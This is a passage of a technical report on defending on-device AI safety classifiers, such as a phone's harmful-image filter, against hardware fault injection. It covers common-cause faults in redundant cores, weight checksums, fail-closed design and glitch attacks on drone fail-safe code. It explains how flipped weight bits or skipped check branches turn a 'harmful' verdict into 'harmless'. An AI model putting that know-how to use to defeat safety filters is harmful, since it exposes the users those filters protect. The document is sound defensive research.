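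|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the six glitches caused faults in every core. Most of the faults were in the top bits of the number, which had the least time to spare before the clock edge. Copies of one design have nearly the same slow paths, so they tend to fail in similar places. But the charts of faulty bits combine all the glitches, so it is unclear how often the six cores held the same wrong number.

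Small differences between the cores gave a little protection. Each core had its own wiring layout, and the fifth glitch affected only core 1, so the other five would have outvoted it. Electromagnetic pulses acted more locally than clock glitches, and their faults clustered around core 4. But this chip had large, 180-nanometre features. The cores on a phone processor are much smaller, so one coil could cover several of them.

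### Three processors reading one wrong weight

Copies can also share data. Suppose three processors each compute a filter's "harmful" score from the same stored INT8 weights, and the last layer has three inputs with activations of 2, 1 and 0.5. The weights are 120, 80 and −40, with a scale of 0.01, so the score is

0.01 × (120 × 2 + 80 × 1 − 40 × 0.5) = 3.00

The "harmless" score is 1.00, so the phone blurs the picture. Now a fault flips the top bit of the first weight, which changes 120 to −8:

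0.01 × (−8 × 2 + 80 × 1 − 40 × 0.5) = 0.44

| Weights | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Harmful |
| One shared copy, corrupted | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Harmless |
| Three separate copies, one corrupted | 0.44 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Harmful |

In the second row, all three processors compute correctly and produce identical scores. Comparing scores instead of verdicts would therefore not reveal the fault, nor would adding a fourth processor or repeating the run.

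Real lockstep designs have this kind of sharing. Antmicro's *Dual Core Lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) describes a processor whose second core cannot read the main core's memories and receives a delayed copy of the main core's data. This works for finding faults inside the cores, but a value that is already wrong when it leaves memory reaches both cores. SafeLS also feeds its two cores from a single set of inputs. SafeLS's cache, the memory nearest the cores, has parity protection, which adds one check bit to a group of bits. Parity catches a single flipped bit but misses any even number of flips, so it would miss about half of the errors that scramble a whole group at random.

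### The same weak moment in every copy

Copies of the same software share the same weaknesses, so if skipping a certain branch makes one copy classify an input as harmless, skipping it has the same effect in the others. If the copies run in step on separate cores, one glitch could make them all skip that branch at once. If they run one after another, the attacker has to cause the fault at least twice, but what worked on the first run will probably work on the next.

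Faults that hit every copy at once undermine the usual calculation for a majority vote, which assumes that copies fail independently. Suppose an attacker's attempts corrupt each of three copies 10% of the time on average. If the failures are independent, at least two copies fail 2.8% of the time. But if one in ten of the attacker's settings corrupts all three copies every time and the others never work, the vote fails 10% of the time. A single copy would fail just as often, so the vote gives no protection.

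### The fraction that voting cannot remove

Safety engineers describe shared causes with a number called β. Here, β is the fraction of the faults corrupting any one copy that corrupt all three identically. If a disturbance corrupts a given copy with probability p, it corrupts all three together with probability βp. Otherwise, each copy fails independently with a probability of roughly q = (1 − β)p. The majority is then wrong with probability

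βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³)

With p = 1% and an invented β of 10%, the common-cause part is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%, and the independent part adds about 0.02%. The total of 0.12% is about four times the 0.03% that the formula gives for fully independent copies. Extra copies can shrink only the independent part, so even with fifty copies the vote would be wrong 0.1% of the time.

The table also includes an attacker whose disturbance corrupts a copy 20% of the time. The last column is for a filter that shows a picture only if all three copies allow it.

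| β | Majority wrong, p = 1% | Majority wrong, p = 20% | All three wrong, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 1% | 20% | 20% |

At p = 20%, a β of 10% hardly changes the majority vote's failure rate, because two independent faults already coincide often. The same β triples the unanimous rule's failure rate, so much of the advantage of requiring unanimity depends on keeping β low.

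For random failures in programmable electronics, exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* cites a typical β range of 0.5% to 5% from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. These values do not apply to an attack, because the attacker chooses the disturbance. A laser aimed at one of three cores might have a β near zero, while a clock glitch could have a much higher β. For a corrupted weight that all three copies read, β is 100%. Attackers have a strong reason to look for such a shared part, because they then need one successful fault instead of two at the same time. At p = 1%, raising β from 0 to 100% makes an attack about 34 times as likely to work.

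### A laser against codes and copies

Duplicating a whole circuit takes up a lot of chip area, so designers sometimes add a few check bits instead. In *Beware of Insufficient Redundancy*, Bartkewitz, Bettendorf and colleagues (2022) tested whether a laser flips more bits than such a code can detect. Their 40-nanometre chip contained several versions of one encryption circuit. Three versions added 1, 3 or 4 check bits to every four bits of data, enough to detect any 1, 2 or 3 wrong bits respectively. Another contained the circuit twice and compared the results.

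The researchers ignored what they knew about the chip's layout and fired single laser shots across each circuit. The table gives the share of shots that produced an undetected wrong output that could help find the secret key.

| Protection | Area | Larger laser spot | Smaller laser spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 57.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 check bit | 1.55 | 0.31% | 0.41% |
| 3 check bits | 2.15 | 0.03% | 0.08% |
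| 4 check bits | 2.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Duplication | 1.87 | 0% | 0% |

Faults revealed the keys of the versions with one and three check bits. Their codes worked as designed, but even the smaller spot was much larger than the smallest logic gates, so one shot sometimes flipped more bits than the code could handle. More than 50,000 attempts on the duplicated version produced no useful fault, and it took 27% less area than the version with four check bits. That result is still compatible with an average rate of useful faults of up to about 0.006%, or one in 17,000.

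Duplication worked because a single spot was unlikely to cause matching errors in both copies. Bartkewitz and colleagues expect such errors to become even less likely as transistors shrink, because each shot disturbs several gates and supposedly identical circuits respond differently. That argument is convincing for an encryption circuit with a 64-bit output but much weaker for a filter that compares one-bit verdicts. A designer who wants the protection measured here should therefore also compare the scores or the values inside the model. The study didn't test clock or voltage glitches, which would have reached both copies.

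An attacker who uses more than one laser spot does not need a shared cause. Bartkewitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two beams put identical faults into two copies, although the attackers had to know exactly where the matching cells were. The second beam could instead target the circuit that compares the copies. *SYNFI* (2022) simulated this on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with two cores in lockstep. With one core already corrupted, a single further fault in the error-detection circuit could suppress the alarm. Abdellatif and Hériveaux, who work for the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, studied double laser faults on a commercial security chip after finding that it resisted single ones.

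### Safety-certified car chips under attack

The most widely used redundant processors are in cars. The industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, has ratings from ASIL-A to ASIL-D, the strictest. Chips for the most demanding tasks usually use lockstep to protect their processor cores.

The most relevant attack study is by Wiersma and Pareja, who tested two microcontrollers rated ASIL-D. They first measured how the chips responded to faults, then attacked the debugging interfaces, as a real attacker might. Each setup took about a week to prepare, but an attacker who had found the right settings could repeat the attack in less than an hour. They conclude that the safety mechanisms alone are not enough to provide security. This conclusion covers the mechanisms as a group, so it does not establish whether two lockstep cores made the same error or the fault struck something outside them.

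Later attacks on car electronics also succeeded, though they provide less evidence about lockstep. In *Bypassing debug password protection on the RH850 family using fault injection*, Azalbert (2026) used voltage glitches on a car chip rated ASIL-B. The attack bypassed the debug password within minutes on every locked control unit tried. A professional tool needed fewer than 100 attempts, and one costing €30 to €50 needed about 7,000. Azalbert also cites a 2022 attack on an ASIL-D chip from the same family, which the manufacturer sells for power steering.

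In *Fuzzy Fault Injection Attacks Against Secure Automotive Bootloaders* (2023), Pozzobon, Weiss and colleagues ran unauthorised code on gateway controllers from Volkswagen and BMW without modifying the hardware. With randomly chosen pulse settings, 9 of 10,256,642 attempts on the Volkswagen unit, or about one in 1.1 million, sent the processor to the part of memory where an attacker's code would be. The chip in that unit has four cores of three different types, so these attempts did not test lockstep, in which matched cores check each other. None of the attacks targeted a classifier. Debug locks and update checks may depend on circuits that lockstep does not compare, while a classifier's arithmetic could run entirely inside the protected cores.

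A chip with a safety rating can still be attacked successfully, because the rating is about random failures. Sarraseca and colleagues give the example of a braking function that runs every 50 milliseconds and must reach a decision within 200. If the chip detects an error in one run, a later run can still brake in time, provided that two errors in a row are sufficiently unlikely. With one random error per million runs, two in a row would happen once in a trillion, but an attacker who can spoil 20% of runs would spoil two in a row 4% of the time.

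The tests differ in the same way. In *Fault Injection Analysis for Automotive Safety and Security*, the tool vendor Optima models a random transient fault as a single upset, and laser and electromagnetic attacks as multiple upsets. Engineers can also test a finished chip in a particle beam. *Trikarenos* describes neutron and proton tests of the three-core Trikarenos chip. ECC corrected every error in the memory it protected, and the lockstep mechanism also corrected errors. These results are strong evidence that the chip can survive radiation, but not that it can resist an aimed attack.

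### Keeping the copies from failing together

For a small image filter, separate copies of the weights probably give the most protection for their overhead, because a fault in one copy doesn't affect every processor. An INT8 model the size of ResNet-18 takes up about 12 megabytes, so three copies need about 35, which fits easily in a phone's memory. Three copies of a text guard with billions of weights would take up far too much. The copies must also be stored separately in flash. If the phone loads one copy into DRAM and duplicates it there, any error in the first copy spreads to the others.

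Separate copies can still have matching errors if they are stored the same way. In the memory experiment by Breier and colleagues, errors recurred at the same addresses. Storing one copy with every bit inverted would help against faults that change bits in only one direction. For example, a fault that forces the top bit to 1 would corrupt the weight 3 (00000011), but the inverted copy, 11111100, already has a 1 there and would still decode to 3. Inverting the bits adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't help if the fault flips bits in both directions.

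Offsetting the copies in time makes a brief disturbance hit them at different steps. Texas Instruments offsets two lockstep processors by two clock cycles for this reason, and SafeLS typically uses two or three. The offset requires only some storage for the delayed signals and makes detection slightly later. At 2.5 gigahertz, two cycles last 0.8 nanoseconds, so a 20-nanosecond disturbance would cover the same instruction in both cores. Sarraseca and colleagues' claim that, with an offset, a fault affecting both cores cannot produce identical errors is therefore too strong for an attack. A longer offset would help more but require more storage. Running the copies one after another gives the longest offset but takes two or three times as long.

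Physically separating the copies works best against lasers and, to a lesser extent, electromagnetic pulses. It requires longer wiring and more layout work, and a coil wide enough to cover both copies defeats it. It does not protect against faults injected through a shared clock or power supply.

Giving each copy its own power supply forces an attacker to disturb two lines instead of one, but the chip needs extra regulators and connections, and phones have little room for either. An attacker who has opened the phone may still be able to reach both lines, and an electromagnetic pulse from a coil can disturb them together. With separate clocks, the copies drift out of sync and the voter has to wait for the slowest.

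Implementing each copy differently addresses the weak moment they share. Letting the design software lay out each copy in its own way takes little effort, and Bartkewitz and colleagues expect it to make identical faults less likely. A filter could go further and use two models with different weights and code. One corrupted weight or skipped instruction would then be unlikely to affect both in the same way, and even without a fault, one model might catch some pictures that the other misses. But the developer would have to train, test and update both models, and the models would sometimes disagree when nothing was wrong. The phone would need a rule for settling those disagreements, which would arise for 200 of every 10,000 pictures if the models disagreed on 2% of them.

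Designers can test some of these choices before making a chip. *Laser Attack Benchmark Suite* (Amornpaisannon, Diavastos and colleagues, 2020) presents a free tool that adds redundancy to a design and simulates laser faults. Its examples include an attack on a neural network, but the redundancy was tested on an encryption circuit. Because the tool works from a chip's source code, before the parts have been laid out, it can show what happens if two copies fail together but not whether a single laser spot would reach both.

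## Detecting faults and choosing the safe outcome

Comparing redundant copies reveals a fault only if the copies disagree. Other defences check for the disturbance itself, changed weights, or results that break a known rule. Any of these methods can raise an alarm, after which the device must choose how to handle the picture.

### Sensors for voltage, clock and light

A voltage sensor raises an alarm when the supply voltage leaves its normal range, and a clock sensor raises one when a clock period is too short. Some security chips also have light sensors, which react when someone opens the package and light reaches the silicon. A narrow laser spot can miss a light sensor elsewhere on the chip. A laser can also change flash memory while the device is off and no sensor is working.

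Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues write in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data* that conventional glitch detectors need careful tuning and usually catch only certain types of glitch. Their 2024 detector instead applies a small neural network to the clock signal, which a drop in the supply voltage also distorts. The network sorts each recording into one of three classes: no glitch, a glitch that leaves the chip running, or a glitch that resets it. On one microcontroller, it was right 99.2% of the time. It recognised every glitch-free recording and 99.9% of the glitches that left the chip running, the type that could silently change the safety classifier's verdict.

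The test was easier than real use would be. The researchers balanced the classes by leaving out many glitches of other strengths, which also made the remaining classes easier to tell apart. They recorded the signal with an oscilloscope and left real-time detection to future work.

False alarms could also be a serious problem. The experiment produced only about 450 glitch-free recordings, so even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could have a false alarm rate of up to about 0.7%. Each recording covers eight microseconds, so a detector that ran continuously would judge 125,000 of them a second. At that rate, even one false alarm per million recordings would mean one every eight seconds on average.

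In their review of secure hardware for neural networks, Lee and colleagues describe a sensor made from a small encryption circuit on the same chip as the accelerator. The circuit repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a value, which should come back unchanged. Encryption is very sensitive to errors, so a glitch that disturbs the accelerator will probably also corrupt this value. The circuit added 5.9% to the chip's area and caught all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in the tests. It cannot detect a fault confined to another part of the chip, such as one from a well-aimed laser.

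### Checking the stored weights

A weight check can find corrupted weights after a pulse has ended, while a sensor must detect the pulse as it happens. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides a model's INT8 weights into groups and stores a two-bit signature for each. The program adds up the weights in a group, then divides the sum separately by 256 and by 128, rounding down each time. Each result gives one bit of the signature, which is 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even.

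Suppose a group contains the weights 3, −20, 45 and 10, which add up to 38. Both results are 0, so the signature is 00.

| Fault | New sum | Signature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit of 3 flips, giving −125 | −90 | 11 | Alarm |
| Top bits of 3 and 10 flip, giving −125 and −118 | −218 | 10 | Alarm |
| Top bits of 3 and −20 flip, giving −125 and 108 | 38 | 00 | Missed |
| Lowest bit of 3 flips, giving 2 | 37 | 00 | Missed |

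In the third row, one weight falls by 128 and the other rises by 128, so the sum stays the same. An attacker who knew the groups could choose such pairs. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add, and builds each group from weights far apart in memory. A pair of top-bit flips in one group would still cancel about half the time, but the attacker could not tell which pairs would cancel.

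The fourth row matters less because the weight hardly changes. Flips in the second-highest bit are a bigger gap because they change a weight by 64, but this changes the signature only about half the time. Li and colleagues suggest adding a third signature bit to defend against attackers who avoid the top bit.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) detects changed weights using a hash, a short number calculated from a long list of data. The program combines a running value with the next weight, looks up the result in a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255, and takes the entry it finds as the new running value. Every step is reversible, so changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, the hash stays the same by chance about one time in 256. To save time, HASHTAG hashes only the layers an attacker would most want to corrupt.

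*LM-Fix* describes a way to check a language model's weights indirectly. The check runs a fixed test text through the model, generates one token, and compares the numbers computed in the final layer with stored ones. A damaged weight usually changes these numbers, as does an error in the chip's fast memory or arithmetic that is present during the test. Longer test texts reveal more faults. With a one-token text, the check found only 8% to 48% of single random bit flips, depending on the model.

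The table gives results for RADAR on ResNet-18, HASHTAG on six image classifiers, and LM-Fix on ten language models with a test text of 200 tokens.

| Method | Detection in tests | Extra time | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 9.6 of 10 chosen flips on average | 1.8% | Cancelling pairs, flips in lower bits |
| HASHTAG | All 50 attacks on each model | Under 1% | Faults in layers without a hash |
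| LM-Fix | 91.1% to 99.8% of single random flips | 1.0% to 7.7% | Mostly flips in the lowest bits |

These detection rates can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. RADAR's figure is the share of individual flips detected, although detecting one flip is enough to raise an alarm. HASHTAG's figure is the share of whole attacks detected, and those attacks chose bits in the usual way, without trying to avoid the hashed layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers are hashed, so HASHTAG's perfect score was not measured against the attacker they describe. An electromagnetic pulse could also hit an unhashed layer by accident. For a small filter on a phone, hashing every layer would be safer.

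All three tests used flips injected in software. A real pulse may be easier to detect because it changes more weights. Suppose a burst scrambles eight INT8 weights in eight different RADAR groups. Each group's signature would change about half the time, so RADAR would miss all eight faults in about one of every 256 bursts.

A larger burst may be harder to repair. After an alarm, LM-Fix can recalculate up to 50 damaged weights in a layer from a small amount of spare data, which is much faster than reloading a large model, but the largest burst in the Jetson AGX Thor experiment changed 112 weights. RADAR sets every weight in a damaged group to zero. After ten chosen bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%, this repair raised it to about 61%. A safety filter repaired this way would keep running but would probably miss more harmful pictures, so reloading seems better for a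 small model.

A chip can also check each weight on its way from memory to the arithmetic units. Rahaman and colleagues designed a circuit that does this without slowing the accelerator. It detects any single flipped bit in a weight and adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes hardware counters that monitor a running model for abnormal behaviour, find the affected layers and correct weights that are statistical outliers. This correction should work best for extreme values and might miss a wrong INT8 weight that falls within the normal range.

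### Checking the computation

A fault in the arithmetic can change the verdict even if every stored weight is correct. The simplest computation check tests whether values fall within plausible limits. If a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 6, for example, a value of 2,046 is almost certainly wrong. Resetting such values restored accuracy in the simulation by Gaine and colleagues, but limits cannot catch an error that produces a plausible value, such as a sigmoid returning 0.03 instead of 0.97, since both lie between 0 and 1.

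Arithmetic checksums can catch many smaller errors. They rely on the fact that a layer's multiplications and additions give the same total whether a program adds numbers before or after them. Take a layer with two units. Unit 1 has the weights 2 and 0, and unit 2 has the weights 1 and 3. For the activations 1 and 2, the outputs are

Unit 1: 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2

Unit 2: 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7

Before the phone is sold, the developer adds the two units' weights together, position by position, and stores the results, 3 and 3. The phone can then calculate the expected sum of the outputs, 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9, which matches 2 + 7. If a fault changes the 7 to a 3, the outputs add up to 5 and the check fails.

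A second sum can locate the error. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a version that multiplies each output by its position before adding, which here gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 7 = 16. With the faulty output, the plain sum is 4 too low and the second sum is 8 too low. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the second output is wrong, and adding 4 corrects it. This works only if at most one of the outputs being added is wrong.

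A checksum based on weight sums stored in advance can reveal a corrupted weight. In the two-unit example, flipping the top bit of unit 2's first weight changes it from 1 to −127, so the outputs add up to −119 instead of the 9 expected from the stored sums. Some versions of the check instead add the activations of several inputs and pass the total through the same layer. Huang and colleagues, who studied errors in language models, describe this form. It catches a wrong multiplication but misses a weight that was already wrong, because the outputs and the checksum both use that weight and still agree.

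Rounding complicates these checks. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that floating-point arithmetic rounds the two calculations differently, so they can disagree even on fault-free hardware. The designer has to allow some difference, and the check misses any error smaller than this allowance. INT8 models should largely avoid the problem, because a chip can add their products as whole numbers without rounding.

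Checksums also require extra reads from memory, and memory access already limits the speed of many language models. Huang and colleagues found that protecting only selected layers prevented most of the accuracy loss from faults, with a fraction of the overhead of full protection. Checksums do not cover the steps after the last multiplication, such as comparing the score with the threshold.

Kučerák and colleagues recommend classifying a fixed reference picture at regular intervals and comparing the result with a stored answer. This could reveal damaged instructions or settings as well as damaged weights. But a check with one picture can miss a fault that changes the answers only for other pictures. In some of the collapses they examined, the damaged model still gave its original answer for about 23% of pictures, so a one-picture check would miss such a collapse about 23% of the time. A check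 with five pictures would miss it less than 0.1% of the time, if their results were independent. Comparing the raw scores as well as the final class would catch more faults.

A two-class filter needs at least two reference pictures, one for each class, because a filter stuck on "harmless" still classifies a harmless picture correctly. The harmful reference could be a synthetic image that the model scores as harmful, so the phone would not have to store real abuse material.

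The phone can also classify the user's picture twice and compare the scores. The second run would probably reveal a transient fault that had passed before the phone could test a reference picture. Repetition cannot reveal a corrupted weight, so the phone also needs to check the weights.

### Encrypted memory

Encryption keeps weights secret but does not by itself protect them from faults. On the Jetson boards described earlier, flipping one bit in encrypted memory would make 16 bytes decrypt to random data. The attacker could not control the resulting values, but the chip would use them as ordinary weights without raising an alarm.

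The chip needs memory authentication to detect altered data and raise an alarm. It uses a secret key to calculate a check value for each block of data, stores that value, and recalculates it for comparison whenever it reads the block. Lee and colleagues explain that including a count of how often the block has changed also stops an attacker from restoring an old block with its old check value. The chip has to read a whole block to verify any part of it, which can slow a neural network considerably. In one study they cite, choosing the blocks to suit the model improved performance by up to 33%.

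The design that uses an encryption circuit as a sensor also encrypts a parity bit with each weight, which adds less overhead than full authentication. Parity alone misses two bit flips in the same weight, but here even a small fault in the encrypted data scrambles a whole block when the chip decrypts it. If a block held 16 weights with one parity bit each, a scrambled block would pass all 16 checks about once in 65,536 times. Neither this method nor full authentication detects a change to a weight after the chip has decrypted it.

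### Matching defences to faults

No experiment has compared all the defences, so the table is inferred from what each one monitors. A watchdog is a timer that restarts a device if it does not respond in time.

| Defence | Transient fault in the arithmetic | Persistent weight fault | Skipped instruction | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch sensor | If the disturbance reaches the sensor | Only during the pulse | If the disturbance reaches the sensor | No |
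| Weight checksum or hash | No | Yes, at the next check | No | No |
| Memory authentication | No | Yes, at the next read from protected memory | No | No |
| Limits on values | Large errors only | If it causes extreme values | Seldom | No |
| Arithmetic checksum | Yes, in the steps it covers | With weight sums stored in advance | If part of a product is missing | No |
| Known test input | Only during the test | If it changes the test result | Only during the test | With a watchdog |
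| Repeated decision | Yes, unless both runs fail alike | No | Yes, unless both runs skip it | With a watchdog |
| Watchdog | No | No | If the program hangs | Yes |

In experiments by Kučerák and colleagues, a watchdog caught every hang. Small, lasting changes in accuracy were the hardest to detect, because the model would still classify most reference pictures correctly. To detect these changes, Kučerák and colleagues recommend running the model on two or three separate accelerators, which would be hard to justify on a phone.

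### How often to check

Faults can occur while a loaded model is idle, so checking the weights only at loading is not enough. The interval between checks limits how long a persistent fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a security camera classifies ten frames a second and checks its weights every ten minutes. A fault just after a check could affect 6,000 frames before the next one, and a fault at a random moment would affect 3,000 on average.

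*LM-Fix* argues that longer intervals between checks can still be safe because Rowhammer attacks are slow. In one study it cites, causing a useful bit flip in a graphics processor's memory took about 30 hours per memory bank. The argument fails for physical attacks because a single pulse can corrupt a model almost instantly.

A phone filter handles few enough pictures to check its weights for each one. It should check them after classifying the picture but before displaying it, the same point at which LM-Fix checks a language model's reply. If the phone checked before classifying, a fault between the two steps could change the verdict unnoticed. Checking afterwards catches this fault as long as the weight is still wrong.

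### When a fault skips the check

If a fault skips the branch at the end of a check, the program continues as if the check had passed. The attacker may need one fault to corrupt the classifier and another to skip the check, but the second could be easier to cause if the check always runs at the same moment. Sensors can also be defeated, and Gambra and colleagues cite an attack in which fast clock glitches succeeded on a system with a detector circuit.

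A better design makes the final decision depend on the result of the check. Suppose the display software accepts only the code 180 as "allow". The program gets this code by adding 143 from a "harmless" verdict to 37 from a successful weight check. If a fault skips the check, the total stays at 143 and the picture remains blurred. The program must clear the 37 before each picture, or it could reuse the previous result when a fault skips the check. A fault could still skip the branch that compares the total with 180, as with the encoded verdicts described earlier.

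### Blocking when in doubt

A system fails closed if it blocks or stops when it cannot verify its own result. For example, a phone can start with a picture blurred and remove the blur only after it receives a valid "allow". The picture then stays blurred if there is a crash, a timeout or a failed check.

Many disturbances crash a device without producing a wrong answer useful to the attacker. On the Neural Compute Stick 2, about a quarter of the pulses during classification did this. If a filter showed the picture whenever the classifier gave no answer, every such crash would be a successful attack.

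A phone that blocks pictures when in doubt will sometimes block them by mistake. If the checks raised one false alarm per 10,000 pictures and a user received 50 pictures a day, the phone would wrongly block one about every 200 days. Most users would accept that, especially if the phone tried again automatically. At one false alarm per 100 pictures, it would wrongly block one about every two days, and users would soon want to turn the filter off.

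Failing closed also makes denial of service easier. Someone who wants the filter to block everything can cause any detectable disturbance instead of having to produce a particular wrong verdict. On a phone, the owner can usually restart the device. But a hazard detector that stops a factory line or a vehicle may do more harm by stopping than by making a small error. Lee and colleagues point out that real-time systems may need to correct faults and keep running.

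Repeated alarms may also mean that someone is searching for a fault that works. The phone could wait longer after each one, as it does after wrong PIN attempts. If the delay started at one second and doubled each time, the wait after the 20th alarm would be about six days. This would hamper an owner who needs hundreds of attempts, provided that restarting the phone did not reset the delay. It would also let a stranger with a coil lock somebody else's filter for days, so a product would need an upper limit on the delay or a way for a parent to reset it.

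### Glitches in a drone's fail-safe code

A drone has no outcome that is always safe. If it stops its motors, it falls, and hovering uses up the battery. Returning home requires working navigation, and landing immediately may put it in a lake or on a motorway.

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has fail-safe code that chooses between such actions when something goes wrong. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, tested whether voltage glitches could disrupt this choice. They ran parts of the code on a development board with a microcontroller from a family common in flight controllers. The three situations they tested were lost radio contact, a critically low battery and an almost empty battery. Successful glitches most often made the code choose no action. Others produced a wrong action, an invalid value, or the right action with wrong supporting data.

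The researchers then used a flight simulator to see what "no action" would do.

| Situation | Correct response | Response with the action set to "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio contact | Return to launch point | Hover |
| Critical battery | Return to launch point | Hover |
| Emergency battery | Land | Land |

In the first two cases, the drone stayed in the air instead of returning. In the third, it landed anyway. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the landing logic has a higher priority in PX4. The third case is limited evidence that a second route to the safe action can still work when a fault disables the first. The simulation replaced the chosen action with "none", so it did not test whether a real glitch could disable both routes.

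The hardware tests also made the attack easier, because the researchers had simplified the software and the program signalled when the target code was about to run. They did not attack a complete flight controller or a flying drone. The study therefore shows that fail-safe code can itself be a target, but not how often an attack on a real drone would succeed.

PX4 represents "no action" as 0, and faults often turn a value into all zeros. Zeroing may not explain the results, because a fault could instead have skipped the code that chose an action. A designer could still make 0 an invalid value and have the software respond to any invalid value with a cautious action. For a drone, that might mean hovering briefly, then returning or landing as the battery runs down. If a separate processor controlled this sequence, a glitch in the main processor would be less likely to stop it.

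### A layered design for a phone filter

A phone has a much simpler safe outcome, since it can leave the picture blurred. A filter built from these defences could work as follows:

1. The phone blurs every incoming picture and starts a watchdog timer.
2. It decodes and classifies the picture twice, at slightly different times, and compares the scores.
3. It classifies one harmless and one harmful reference picture and compares their scores with stored values.
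4. It calculates a hash of every layer's weights and compares it with a protected record.
5. The results of these checks together form the code for "allow", and the display software removes the blur only if the code is exactly right.
6. After a failed check or a timeout, the phone reloads the model from flash and tries once more. If that also fails, the picture stays blurred.

The layers cover different faults. The second run should catch most transient faults, the hash detects changed weights, and the reference pictures can reveal damaged instructions or settings. If one run of the classifier takes 5 milliseconds, four runs take 20. The hash adds little time for a small model. An app developer could build much of this in software, but only the chip's maker could add glitch sensors and memory authentication.

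Some attacks described earlier would still be possible. A fault could still skip the last comparison or make the app read the filter's setting as "disabled", and an attacker who controlled the phone's software could remove all six steps.

Researchers have tested only parts of such a design together. Lee and colleagues described a chip that combined encrypted parity checks with the encryption-based glitch sensor. Kučerák and colleagues used a watchdog, reloading and a reference picture together, but as laboratory tools to restore their device between trials. RADAR and LM-Fix each combined detection with repair, and were tested with bit flips injected in software. None of these studies tested the full design against pulses on a phone.

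Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates could understate how many faults get through, because one pulse might both corrupt the classifier and make the processor skip a check.
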